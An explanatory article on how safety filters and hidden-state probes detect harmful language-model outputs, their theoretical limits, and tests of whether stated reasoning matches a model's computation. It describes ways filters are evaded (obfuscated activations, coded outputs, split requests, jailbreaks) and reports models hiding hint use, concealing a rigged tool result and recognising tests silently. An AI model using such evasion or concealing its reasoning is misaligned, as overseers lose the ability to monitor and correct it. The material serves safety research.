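# Adversarial camouflage: harmful outputs that look safe in a language model's internal states, and what this means for safety filters

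## How a language model refuses, and where a filter can look

Adversarial camouflage, or latent camouflage, is a possible weakness in the safety of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. Many also add a filter, a separate check that flags harmful content by examining the prompt, the reply or the numbers the model computes while processing them. Camouflage occurs when harmful text produces internal numbers that a given filter cannot distinguish from those of safe text. How often this happens, and which filters it affects, depends on how the model converts text into numbers and back.

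### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer then adds to the numbers in each list and passes the result upward. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. Each list had 512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer and has thousands in current models. Models have from 12 layers to 96 or more, and a 96-layer model produces 96,000 hidden states for a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

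Inside each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens. In models that generate text, it moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. Jurafsky and Martin use the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word is "wide" instead, "it" refers to the road. The hidden states at "it" are identical in both versions because the text up to that point is identical. Any filter that reads hidden states has the same limit, because the states at the fifth word of a request can't depend on the tenth.

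A language model produces a refusal the same way it produces any other text. It takes the last layer's hidden state for the most recent token and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the only candidates were "Sorry", "Sure" and "The", with scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

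Chat software wraps the user's words in a template of fixed formatting tokens. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, read hidden states at two positions. The first is the last instruction token, which ends the user's request, like the question mark in "How long should I boil an egg?" This is the earliest position where a hidden state can reflect the whole request. The second is the last template token, which comes right before the reply. The model computes the first token of its reply from the last layer's state at this position, so that state must contain whatever makes "Sorry" or "Sure" more likely.

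### Refusal as trained behaviour

Next-token prediction does not produce refusals by itself. *The Post-Training Frontier*, a Stanford lecture (Sharma, 2026), describes the usual order of training: first on vast amounts of mostly internet text, then on a smaller amount of more targeted text, then fine-tuning on instructions, and then training on human preferences. After the first stage, a model only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that responded to the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" by saying that the small dog crossed the road.

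Models learn to refuse during the later stages of training, known together as post-training. One way to teach refusal is to pair harmful questions with polite refusals and train the model to reproduce the refusals. Jurafsky and Martin cite work in which adding just 500 safety examples to a large set of ordinary instructions was enough to make models substantially less harmful.

Another way is by comparison. Annotators, or another model, look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. For the question "What is malaria?" the preferred answer might explain the disease, and the rejected one might be "I don't know what malaria is." For a harmful request, the preferred answer is the refusal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a simple method for training on such pairs, direct preference optimisation (DPO). For one pair, training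 pushes down the quantity

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_{\text{preferred}} - g_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Each *g* measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of one answer. It is the logarithm of π/π_ref, where π is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer after the prompt, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model near its starting point. At first the two models give the same probabilities, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, then with β at 0.1 the loss drops to 0.626, and further changes in that direction lower it more. Earlier methods needed a separate model to score answers and a reinforcement-learning loop. DPO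 needs neither, but according to Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on post-training, researchers didn't find data and settings with which it worked until about the autumn of 2023.

The DPO formula contains only the probabilities of answers, not hidden states. DPO can therefore make a refusal likely without directly training the model to separate the hidden states of harmful and harmless text. These may still move apart as a side effect, but whether they do has to be measured.

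Refusals that come from training can also fail. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In the three-token example above, raising the score of "Sure" from 2 to 5 would be enough, because its probability would rise from 11% to 72%. Extraction is a broader term for getting a model to reveal information that its training or filters should withhold, such as memorised passages of training text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) say they add filters because current training techniques do not make models reliably reject harmful queries.

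### Where a filter can look

A filter can read the text, the hidden states, or both. The choice settles what it has any chance of catching.

| What the filter reads | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt text | A request whose wording shows its aim, before any reply exists | A request whose aim stays implicit; whether the model will answer or refuse |
| Completion text | Harmful content in plain words, whatever prompt produced it | Content whose meaning depends on the prompt |
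| Prompt and completion together (an exchange classifier) | A reply that looks innocent until one reads the question | Harm that the classifier does not recognise even in context |
| Hidden states at one layer | What the model has computed about the text so far, token by token | Anything that this layer does not represent in a form the filter can use |
| Hidden states at several layers | The same, including features that appear at only some depths | Features that the filter's training examples never taught it to use |

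The gap in the second row arises because a reply can be ambiguous without its question. "Use the second one, and leave it in for ten minutes" may be about a cake tin or about something harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared filters that read the prompt and reply separately with one that reads them together. They invited people to attack two systems built at Anthropic and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The system with separate filters for prompts and completions had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. The system with an exchange classifier, which rereads the reply in context as the model writes it, had 2 in 226,000. That is about half the rate per query, though with a count of only 2, much of the difference could be due to chance. The exchange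 classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that a hidden state is a fixed function of the text the model has processed, so an ideal reader with all of that text could do at least as well as an ideal reader of the hidden states. In practice, hidden states are still useful because a small filter can reuse the model's interpretation of the text, whereas a second language model would have to interpret the text from scratch.

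Whether a filter is more accurate reading hidden states or text depends on the task. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a small filter on the hidden states of Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. In long sessions where the model used software tools, this filter caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a text filter made from the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. But the hidden-state filter was trained on more than a million labelled passages of this kind, while Kimi K3 was given only a written policy. On short, isolated requests, the text filters did better when false alarms had to be rare.

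### Probes

The usual tool for reading hidden states is a probe, a small classifier trained on them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In a simplified example, a question about boiling eggs produces the hidden state (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), and the probe has weights (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and a threshold of 2.5. The sum is 0.6 − 0.4 + 1.8 = 2.0, which is below the threshold, so the filter lets the question through.

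Suppose a harmful request produces the state (2.0, −1.0, 0.0). The sum is again 2.4 − 0.4 + 0 = 2.0, so this request passes too. The probe measures hidden states only along the direction its weights define, and the two states have the same value along that direction. A second probe with weights (1, 0, 0) and a threshold of 1 would score the earlier state 0.5 and this one 2.0, and would flag only the harmful one. Whether a state is camouflaged therefore always depends on the probe, and one probe's failure to separate two kinds of text does not show that the model represents them alike.

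Developers train the probe by running labelled examples through the model, saving the hidden states and adjusting the probe's weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The final weights depend on which examples they choose. If they train the probe on refused and answered requests, for instance, its weights may end up close to the refusal direction, along which those two groups differ most on average.

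Real probes combine information from many tokens, and sometimes from several layers. The basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues describe averages the weighted sums over all the tokens in a prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version that joins the hidden states of several layers into one longer list before applying the weights. Alfano and colleagues give their probe a running memory, so that the score at each token also reflects earlier parts of the conversation. Their probe still has only about 350,000 adjustable numbers. All of these probes are inexpensive to run. The best ones that Kramár and colleagues tested performed about as well as a filter made by prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

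### Measuring a filter's errors

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its recall is the share of harmful items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A filter that flags everything has perfect recall but is useless, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false-positive rate.

A filter's false-positive rate has to be very low because nearly all traffic is harmless. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms. If there are also 100 harmful requests and the filter has a recall of 90%, it catches 90 of them, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. This is why researchers usually fix a low false-positive rate first and then report recall. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set every filter to flag exactly 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts and kept each threshold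 fixed for all the tests on harmful prompts.

Another common figure, AUROC, needs no threshold at all. It is the probability that a random harmful item scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful item scores higher in five of the six pairs of one harmful and one harmless item, so the AUROC is 0.83. But a threshold high enough to avoid flagging any harmless item catches only one of the two harmful ones.

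The same thing happens at full scale. One of Karne's linear probes had an AUROC of 0.91 on indirectly worded harmful requests, but it flagged only 43% of them at the 1% setting. Gao tested a filter for high-stakes prompts that combined hidden states with the visible text. It reached an AUROC of 0.957 but detected only 64.2% of those prompts at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that a filter is usable, even though it is good evidence that the filter can rank items.

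A false-positive rate also depends on the harmless text used to measure it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes on four models flagged between 0% and 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, at the same threshold. The rate also depends on what counts as one item. Gao calculates that if a filter has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step of a task, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1%. For a model that works through long tasks on its own, a rate per message can badly understate how often the filter will interrupt someone.

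Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer from the model and filter together. In the tests reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), filters on prompts and completions reduced it from 86% to less than 5%. Alfano and colleagues ran their probe on successful attacks that an automated attacker had already found against Beam, and counted an attack as blocked if the probe flagged it by the end of the reply. The estimated rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, 16 of the 88 harmful goals still had at least one successful attack with the probe, compared with 77 without it. This count matters more when an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. The automated attacker also had no feedback from the probe, so these results don't show how well the filter would hold up against someone who adapts to it.

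## What theory says about hiding from a filter

An experiment can show that a particular filter missed a harmful output, but not whether any other filter could have caught it. We can partly answer that question with theory, starting with what the best possible reader could do. A reader is any method that takes in hidden states and returns a judgement about the text.

### What the last layer must reveal

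Leaving out a rescaling step, the formula that turns the latest token's last-layer state *h* into next-token probabilities is

$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh)$$

where *W* is a fixed table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Nothing else about the text enters the formula, so two contexts with the same *h* must have the same probabilities. It follows that two contexts with different probabilities must have different last-layer states. If one prompt gives "Sure" a probability of 11% and another gives it 72%, their states differ, and a reader with access to every number and unlimited computing power could tell them apart. Perfect camouflage against such a reader is impossible.

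This argument applies to the model's probabilities for the next token, not to the token it draws. At 11%, the model draws "Sure" about once in nine tries, from the same state that usually leads to "Sorry". Someone who sends the prompt ten times has about a 70% chance of getting "Sure" at least once, and nothing in that state predicts which attempts will produce it. The hidden states differ only one step later, when the model processes the token it has drawn, which is a reason to keep reading them during the reply.

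The argument also applies only to the last layer. In a middle layer, two contexts could have the same state at the latest token and still end up with different probabilities, because attention in later layers can bring in information from earlier tokens.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, in a transformer that generates text from left to right, any two different prompts almost surely have different final states at their last token. They treat the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is smooth in a strict sense (real-analytic), so it is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first possibility by showing that the states differ for at least one choice of parameters. Random starting parameters have zero probability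 of landing in a set with no volume, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it. Exceptions have to be constructed deliberately, for example by giving two tokens exactly the same starting list of numbers.

Computers round numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also checked whether different prompts produce identical states in practice. They compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, counting two states as a match if they were less than 0.000001 apart. They found no matches in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. They also reconstructed 100 prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. They conclude that when a probe fails, the reason is not that the hidden states lack information.

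### Differences that a classifier cannot use

That conclusion is less reassuring than it sounds, because the theorem applies to every pair of different prompts. For example, "How long should I boil an egg?" has a different state from the same question without its question mark. A filter needs a rule that separates harmful texts from harmless ones, including texts it wasn't trained on.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to a family *V* of classifiers available to the reader:

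$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

Here *Y* is the label, harmful or harmless, and *X* is the hidden state. *H_V(Y)* is the lowest average error that any classifier in the family can reach without seeing the state, and *H_V(Y | X)* is the lowest when the classifier sees it. The error on each text is −log₂ of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If the family contains every possible classifier, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

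Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. A text is harmful when the two numbers are equal. Without the state, the best prediction is a 50% probability for each label, which has an error of one bit. A classifier that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every harmful text and −1 for every harmless one, so its error is zero. The state therefore provides one bit of information about the label.

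A linear probe gets no usable information from the same state. The harmful states are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any weights that raise the score of one lower the score of the other by the same amount. The same is true of the harmless pair. The best a linear probe can do is give every state a 50% probability of being harmful, and its AUROC is 0.5 whatever its weights. A high threshold could still flag one of the harmful states, but no threshold catches both without also flagging a harmless one. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding can hold a lot of information in total but little that a limited classifier can use.

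Further computation can make such information usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which contain an opponent's plans but are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Decryption adds no information, but it makes the plans easy to read. A language model's layers can have the same effect. If a later layer multiplied the two numbers in the earlier example and stored the product, a linear probe on that layer would make no mistakes. A probe can therefore miss harmful text at one layer but detect it at a later one.

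In this theory, a larger family of classifiers never does worse than a smaller one it contains, because it includes all the same classifiers. In practice, a developer has to choose one classifier using a limited set of examples, and a larger family makes it easier to fit chance patterns in those examples.

Whether harmful text looks safe inside a model thus always depends on how the hidden states are read. A claim that it looks safe is incomplete without the layer, the token position, the type of classifier and the examples used to train it. The same applies to studies that measure distances between clusters of hidden states, since distance is only one way of reading them.

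### The directions a linear probe ignores

Because a linear probe gives each hidden state a single score, a state with *d* dimensions can move in *d* − 1 independent directions without changing that score. The probe in the earlier example had weights (1.2, 0.4, 0.9) and gave a score of 2.0 to both (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and (2.0, −1.0, 0.0). These states differ by (1.5, 0, −2.0), a distance of 2.5, but the difference adds 1.8 + 0 − 1.8 = 0 to the score.

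The probe also ignores the direction (1, −3, 0), which adds 1.2 − 1.2 + 0 = 0 to the score. Adding ten times this direction to the first state gives (10.5, −31.0, 2.0), whose score is still 12.6 − 12.4 + 1.8 = 2.0. The states with this score form an infinite plane, and the probe can't distinguish any two points on it.

Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so it can change in 4,095 independent directions without changing a linear probe's score. With ten linear probes, at least 4,086 such directions remain. Nonlinear probes have the same problem because they also reduce each state to one score, but the states with equal scores usually form a curved surface instead of a flat one.

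These numbers alone give little information about risk, because an attacker normally chooses text, not hidden states. The state (10.5, −31.0, 2.0) matters only if some text produces it and the layers above then turn it into a harmful reply, and we can't establish either from geometry. If a model could produce harmful text only from states with a high value along one direction, a probe that read this direction would catch every case, however many other directions it ignored. Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) consider this possibility in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*. They found in experiments that models can produce harmful behaviour with inconspicuous hidden states, although performance fell on a complex task. Only measurements can show how often this happens with ordinary requests.

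### Judging text by its meaning

Filters that read text instead of hidden states face other limits. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) study filters that judge text by its meaning rather than by whether it contains certain words. They apply Rice's theorem to computer code that models write. According to the theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

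Suppose a filter must block programs that print "hello", and one program runs a long calculation and prints "hello" only if the calculation ever finishes. To judge that program, the filter has to work out whether the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can do that for all calculations. This result assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge.

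Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can output any finite text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts break the rule. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. But if outputs have a maximum length, the forbidden texts form a finite list, so a perfect filter exists in principle, though finding or running it may be impractical.

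The theorem also sets no minimum for a filter's average error, since all the mistakes could be on texts that almost never occur, but an attacker will look for those texts. If one use in 1,000 comes from an attacker and one attack in 20 succeeds, a million uses produce 50 harmful replies, however accurate the filter is on ordinary traffic.

Some rules can be enforced perfectly while a program is running. No filter can determine from the code of every possible program whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that intercepts each action of a running program can block the deletion. Amer and colleagues show that this works when the rule names specific actions and the monitor can observe and stop all of them. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm comes from what a reader learns from a text.

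A second result from Glukhov and colleagues does cover outputs of limited length. It makes these assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible change to its output when a user asks for it.
- The user may know how to undo the change, and the filter doesn't know which change it was.
- A changed version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the recipient can undo the change.

Under these assumptions, the filter must either permit everything or permit nothing. Suppose two parents forbid anyone to tell their child about a surprise birthday party. In a private code, "The washing is done" could mean "The party is on Saturday." If the rule covers coded messages and the parents don't know the code, any sentence might break the rule. The proof works the same way, by showing that for any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code swaps them. The perfect filter for bounded outputs is still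 possible because it enforces a fixed list of texts, whereas the rule here depends on what the recipient can decode.

The result is correct but rests on a very strict rule, which forbids any text that someone might be able to decode into something forbidden. If the user explains the code in the prompt, a filter that reads the prompt and reply together (an exchange classifier) also receives the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues say that their result for outputs doesn't apply to such filters.

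Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a user can assemble something harmful from harmless parts collected in separate conversations. A filter that judges each conversation separately can miss this. Reading hidden states wouldn't help, because the states in one conversation contain no information about the others. The user does need to know what to ask for and how to put the parts together, which Glukhov and colleagues accept is not always realistic. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes a formal limit on how much forbidden information a model's answers may leak, and shows that there is a trade-off between this kind of safety and usefulness.

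### Filters with less computing power than the model

Developers usually want a filter to use much less compute than the model it protects. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this difference can be a weakness. In their setting, a filter reads prompts, runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights. Its developers can query the model while training the filter.

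The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several, and the assumption is common but unproved. If a puzzle takes an hour to solve and a filter has one second, the filter can't find out what is inside.

Ball and colleagues use this to show that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some language model and some source of harmful prompts for which no filter much faster than the model can reliably tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The model gives harmful replies to the harmful prompts and behaves like an ordinary model on nearly all the harmless ones.

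The theorem is about "some language model", which Ball and colleagues designed for the proof, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. In the conference version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body might impose a filter without knowing how a model works inside. The filter would then have to work for every model, and one counterexample is enough to show that no such filter exists. This is a good argument against a universal guarantee, but a company that protects a single model needs only a filter that works for that model, and the theorem doesn't show that none exists. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) concludes that there will always be a way through, which goes further than the theorem.

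A related theorem by Ball and colleagues covers filters that read both the prompt and the reply. They show that for every model there is another model and a measure of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful replies from safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The harm depends on consequences that would take still more computation to work out. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They construct the measure of harm as well as the model, so the result does not cover replies whose harm is easy to recognise. They note that a filter for such replies is trivial to build.

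### Filters that share the model's computation

None of these proofs about external filters carries over directly to a filter that reads hidden states. Glukhov and colleagues leave such methods out, but warn that guarantees for them could be hard to establish. Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter needs computing power comparable to the model's and access to its architecture and weights. A probe gets much of this with little extra computation by reusing what the model has already computed.

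In the proof's construction, the external filter cannot read the harmful request, but the model has to recover it before acting on it. The request is then present in the model's computation, so a filter with access to that computation would not need to solve the puzzle itself.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B. The filter is a probe with 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as the model, and it reads the last layer's state at the final token of the text. It caught 98.5% of the harmful items in one dataset and 81.4% in each of two others. On one of those two, it scored better overall than several text filters with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues conclude that the model stores safety information in a linearly separable form, but their results don't show this because the six-layer probe is nonlinear.

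They also argue that hidden states are out of reach for an attacker who can only send prompts. Such an attacker can't read the states but does choose the text that determines them. The 98.5% result came only from plainly worded prompts, since Khatri and colleagues left out that dataset's adversarial prompts. They list robustness to attack as future work.

These theorems also don't guarantee that a given probe can detect a request the model has recovered. The request may be in a form the probe can't use, or at a token it doesn't read. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it may have to spread a long computation over many tokens of its reply. A probe that reads only the end of the prompt would then finish before the model had worked out what the request was.

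## Tests of whether stated reasoning matches the computation

Language models often use words to spread a long computation over many tokens. Developers train many current models to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a filter can read it along with the prompt and the reply. The reasoning is faithful if it reports what produced the answer. If it isn't faithful, a filter that relies on it may accept a plausible explanation while something else determines what the model does.

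### Planting a hint

A hint test adds something to the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then checks whether the model's reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues used worked examples in which the answer was always (A). If a model picks (A) for new questions much more often than it does without this pattern, the pattern must have influenced it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models' answers followed the pattern, but that their reasoning gave a different explanation and didn't mention the examples.

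Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran hint tests on models trained to reason at length. A typical hint is a line in the prompt such as "An expert thinks the answer is B." Jia and Mu (2026) report in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that these models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they relied on it.

It is hard to tell whether a model used a hint. In a test of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic took questions the model had answered wrongly, added a hint about the answer and asked again. If the new answer was correct and the reasoning didn't mention the hint, Anthropic counted the reasoning as unfaithful. But the model might have guessed, as the evaluation group METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). METR ran the same model twice on 198 multiple-choice questions without hints. Of the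 52 questions the model got wrong the first time, it got 16 (31%) right the second time.

The result also varies with the kind of clue. In Anthropic's test, the reasoning acknowledged the clue in 60% of cases when the clue was an expert's opinion, but in none when it was code for grading the answer. A low rate for one kind of clue is therefore weak evidence about the rate for other kinds.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

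Lanham and colleagues shortened a model's stated reasoning to see whether its answer changed. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences each. They cut each sample off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer based on what remained, and compared it with the answer after the full reasoning. If the answer is the same with no reasoning at all, the model probably didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

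The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems. Without reasoning, the model correctly answered 96% of the easiest science questions but only 28% of the algebra problems. With reasoning, it solved 43% of the algebra problems.

They also inserted mistakes into the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6% and picked 4.67% from the list of options. In this case the written reasoning clearly affected the answer.

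The model could also use the reasoning text for computation that the text doesn't describe. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model extra tokens to compute with, and accuracy did not improve. They also had a language model reword the reasoning, in case the original phrasing contained a hidden code, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both results come from one model in 2023, so later models could differ.

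Jia and Mu used a stricter version of the mistake test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, corrupted one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer rose as the tasks got harder:

| Task | Usual accuracy | Wrong answers after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
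| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

This comparison is flawed because the researchers had changed numbers in the maths problems but sentences in the other tasks, so they also ran the missing combinations. Difficulty mattered far more than the type of mistake. Changed sentences led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases on school maths, while changed numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on hard multistep arithmetic.

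Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring has problems on both easy and hard tasks. On easy tasks, the model's answer does not depend on its written reasoning, and on hard tasks, the model follows a bad step before a monitor can intervene. The concern about hard tasks is less convincing for a filter that looks for harmful plans, because if the answer depends on the written steps, the filter can at least read them.

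A language model that reads another model's reasoning may not be able to tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model's reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry solution, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error, first in the problem setup and then in the coordinates of a point. The remark about the setup had no effect on the chance of reaching its final answer, while the remark about the coordinates raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that judged the importance of steps from the text scored above a simple baseline but well below the best achievable score.

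Some measures of faithfulness do not improve as problems get harder. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) maps which steps logically support which others, and counts any influence from outside that support as unfaithful. On this measure, reasoning is less faithful when the model is more uncertain. This is compatible with Jia and Mu's result, because an answer can depend heavily on the reasoning text without following its stated logic. Liu and colleagues also found only a weak and inconsistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so a right answer is poor evidence that the reasoning is faithful.

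### Comparing the text with the hidden states

Lanham and colleagues name as their main limitation that they had no separate way to find out how the model really reached its answers. Hidden states offer one. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, predicted a model's final answer at many points in its reasoning, using three methods:

- A probe read the hidden states up to that point.
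- The researchers cut the reasoning there and made the model answer at once.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named an answer only if the reasoning had settled on one.

On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the text reader became as accurate only much later. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the text reader improved, with zero meaning that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the text reader improved later than the probe even on hard questions.

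In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose the meaning of the term "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90% throughout.

Some of the model's written doubts are genuine. Boppana and colleagues counted the steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These made up 4.5% of steps in ordinary responses, but 2.0% in responses where the probe was confident throughout. The model therefore changed its mind in the text more often when its hidden states also indicated uncertainty, although the text and the hidden states did not reliably shift at the same moment.

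Linear probes did little better than chance. The successful probe learned how much weight to give each token's hidden state, then combined the weighted states.

An answer that a probe can read early didn't necessarily cause the final one. *Drop the Act* (2026) makes the same point about forced answers, which show when an answer can be extracted but not what produced it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a case where the hidden states favoured one answer while the written derivation reached a different value, and the model wrote that its solution matched none of the options. But the paper warns that its method may detect a leaning towards an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

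Hidden states can also help detect unfaithful reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) converted hidden states from several layers into scores for words in the vocabulary, then trained a simple classifier on how these scores changed during the reasoning. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful examples and its accuracy on unfaithful ones, for which chance is 0.5. Over five datasets, the classifier averaged 0.749 for Qwen3 and 0.737 for Llama 3.1. A language model that judged only the text averaged 0.575 for Qwen3. The hidden states helped, but the classifier still misjudged about a quarter of cases.

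### Translating hidden states into text

To train a probe, researchers must decide in advance what it should look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training a model to describe hidden states in ordinary language. They start with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a hidden state *h* and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the state. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt state *ĥ*:

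$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2\right]$$

The description therefore has to include whatever the second copy needs. The formula doesn't require the description to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text. The finished systems accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the hidden states.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

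Another experiment combined a hint test with text descriptions of the model's hidden states. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included code in the prompt that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted both versions into hidden states and added the difference to the model's own state. This increased the share of odd numbers more than a random change did, which is evidence that the description included something that influenced the answer.

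Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised when it was being tested. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted the response as test-aware if any of their descriptions referred to a test. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

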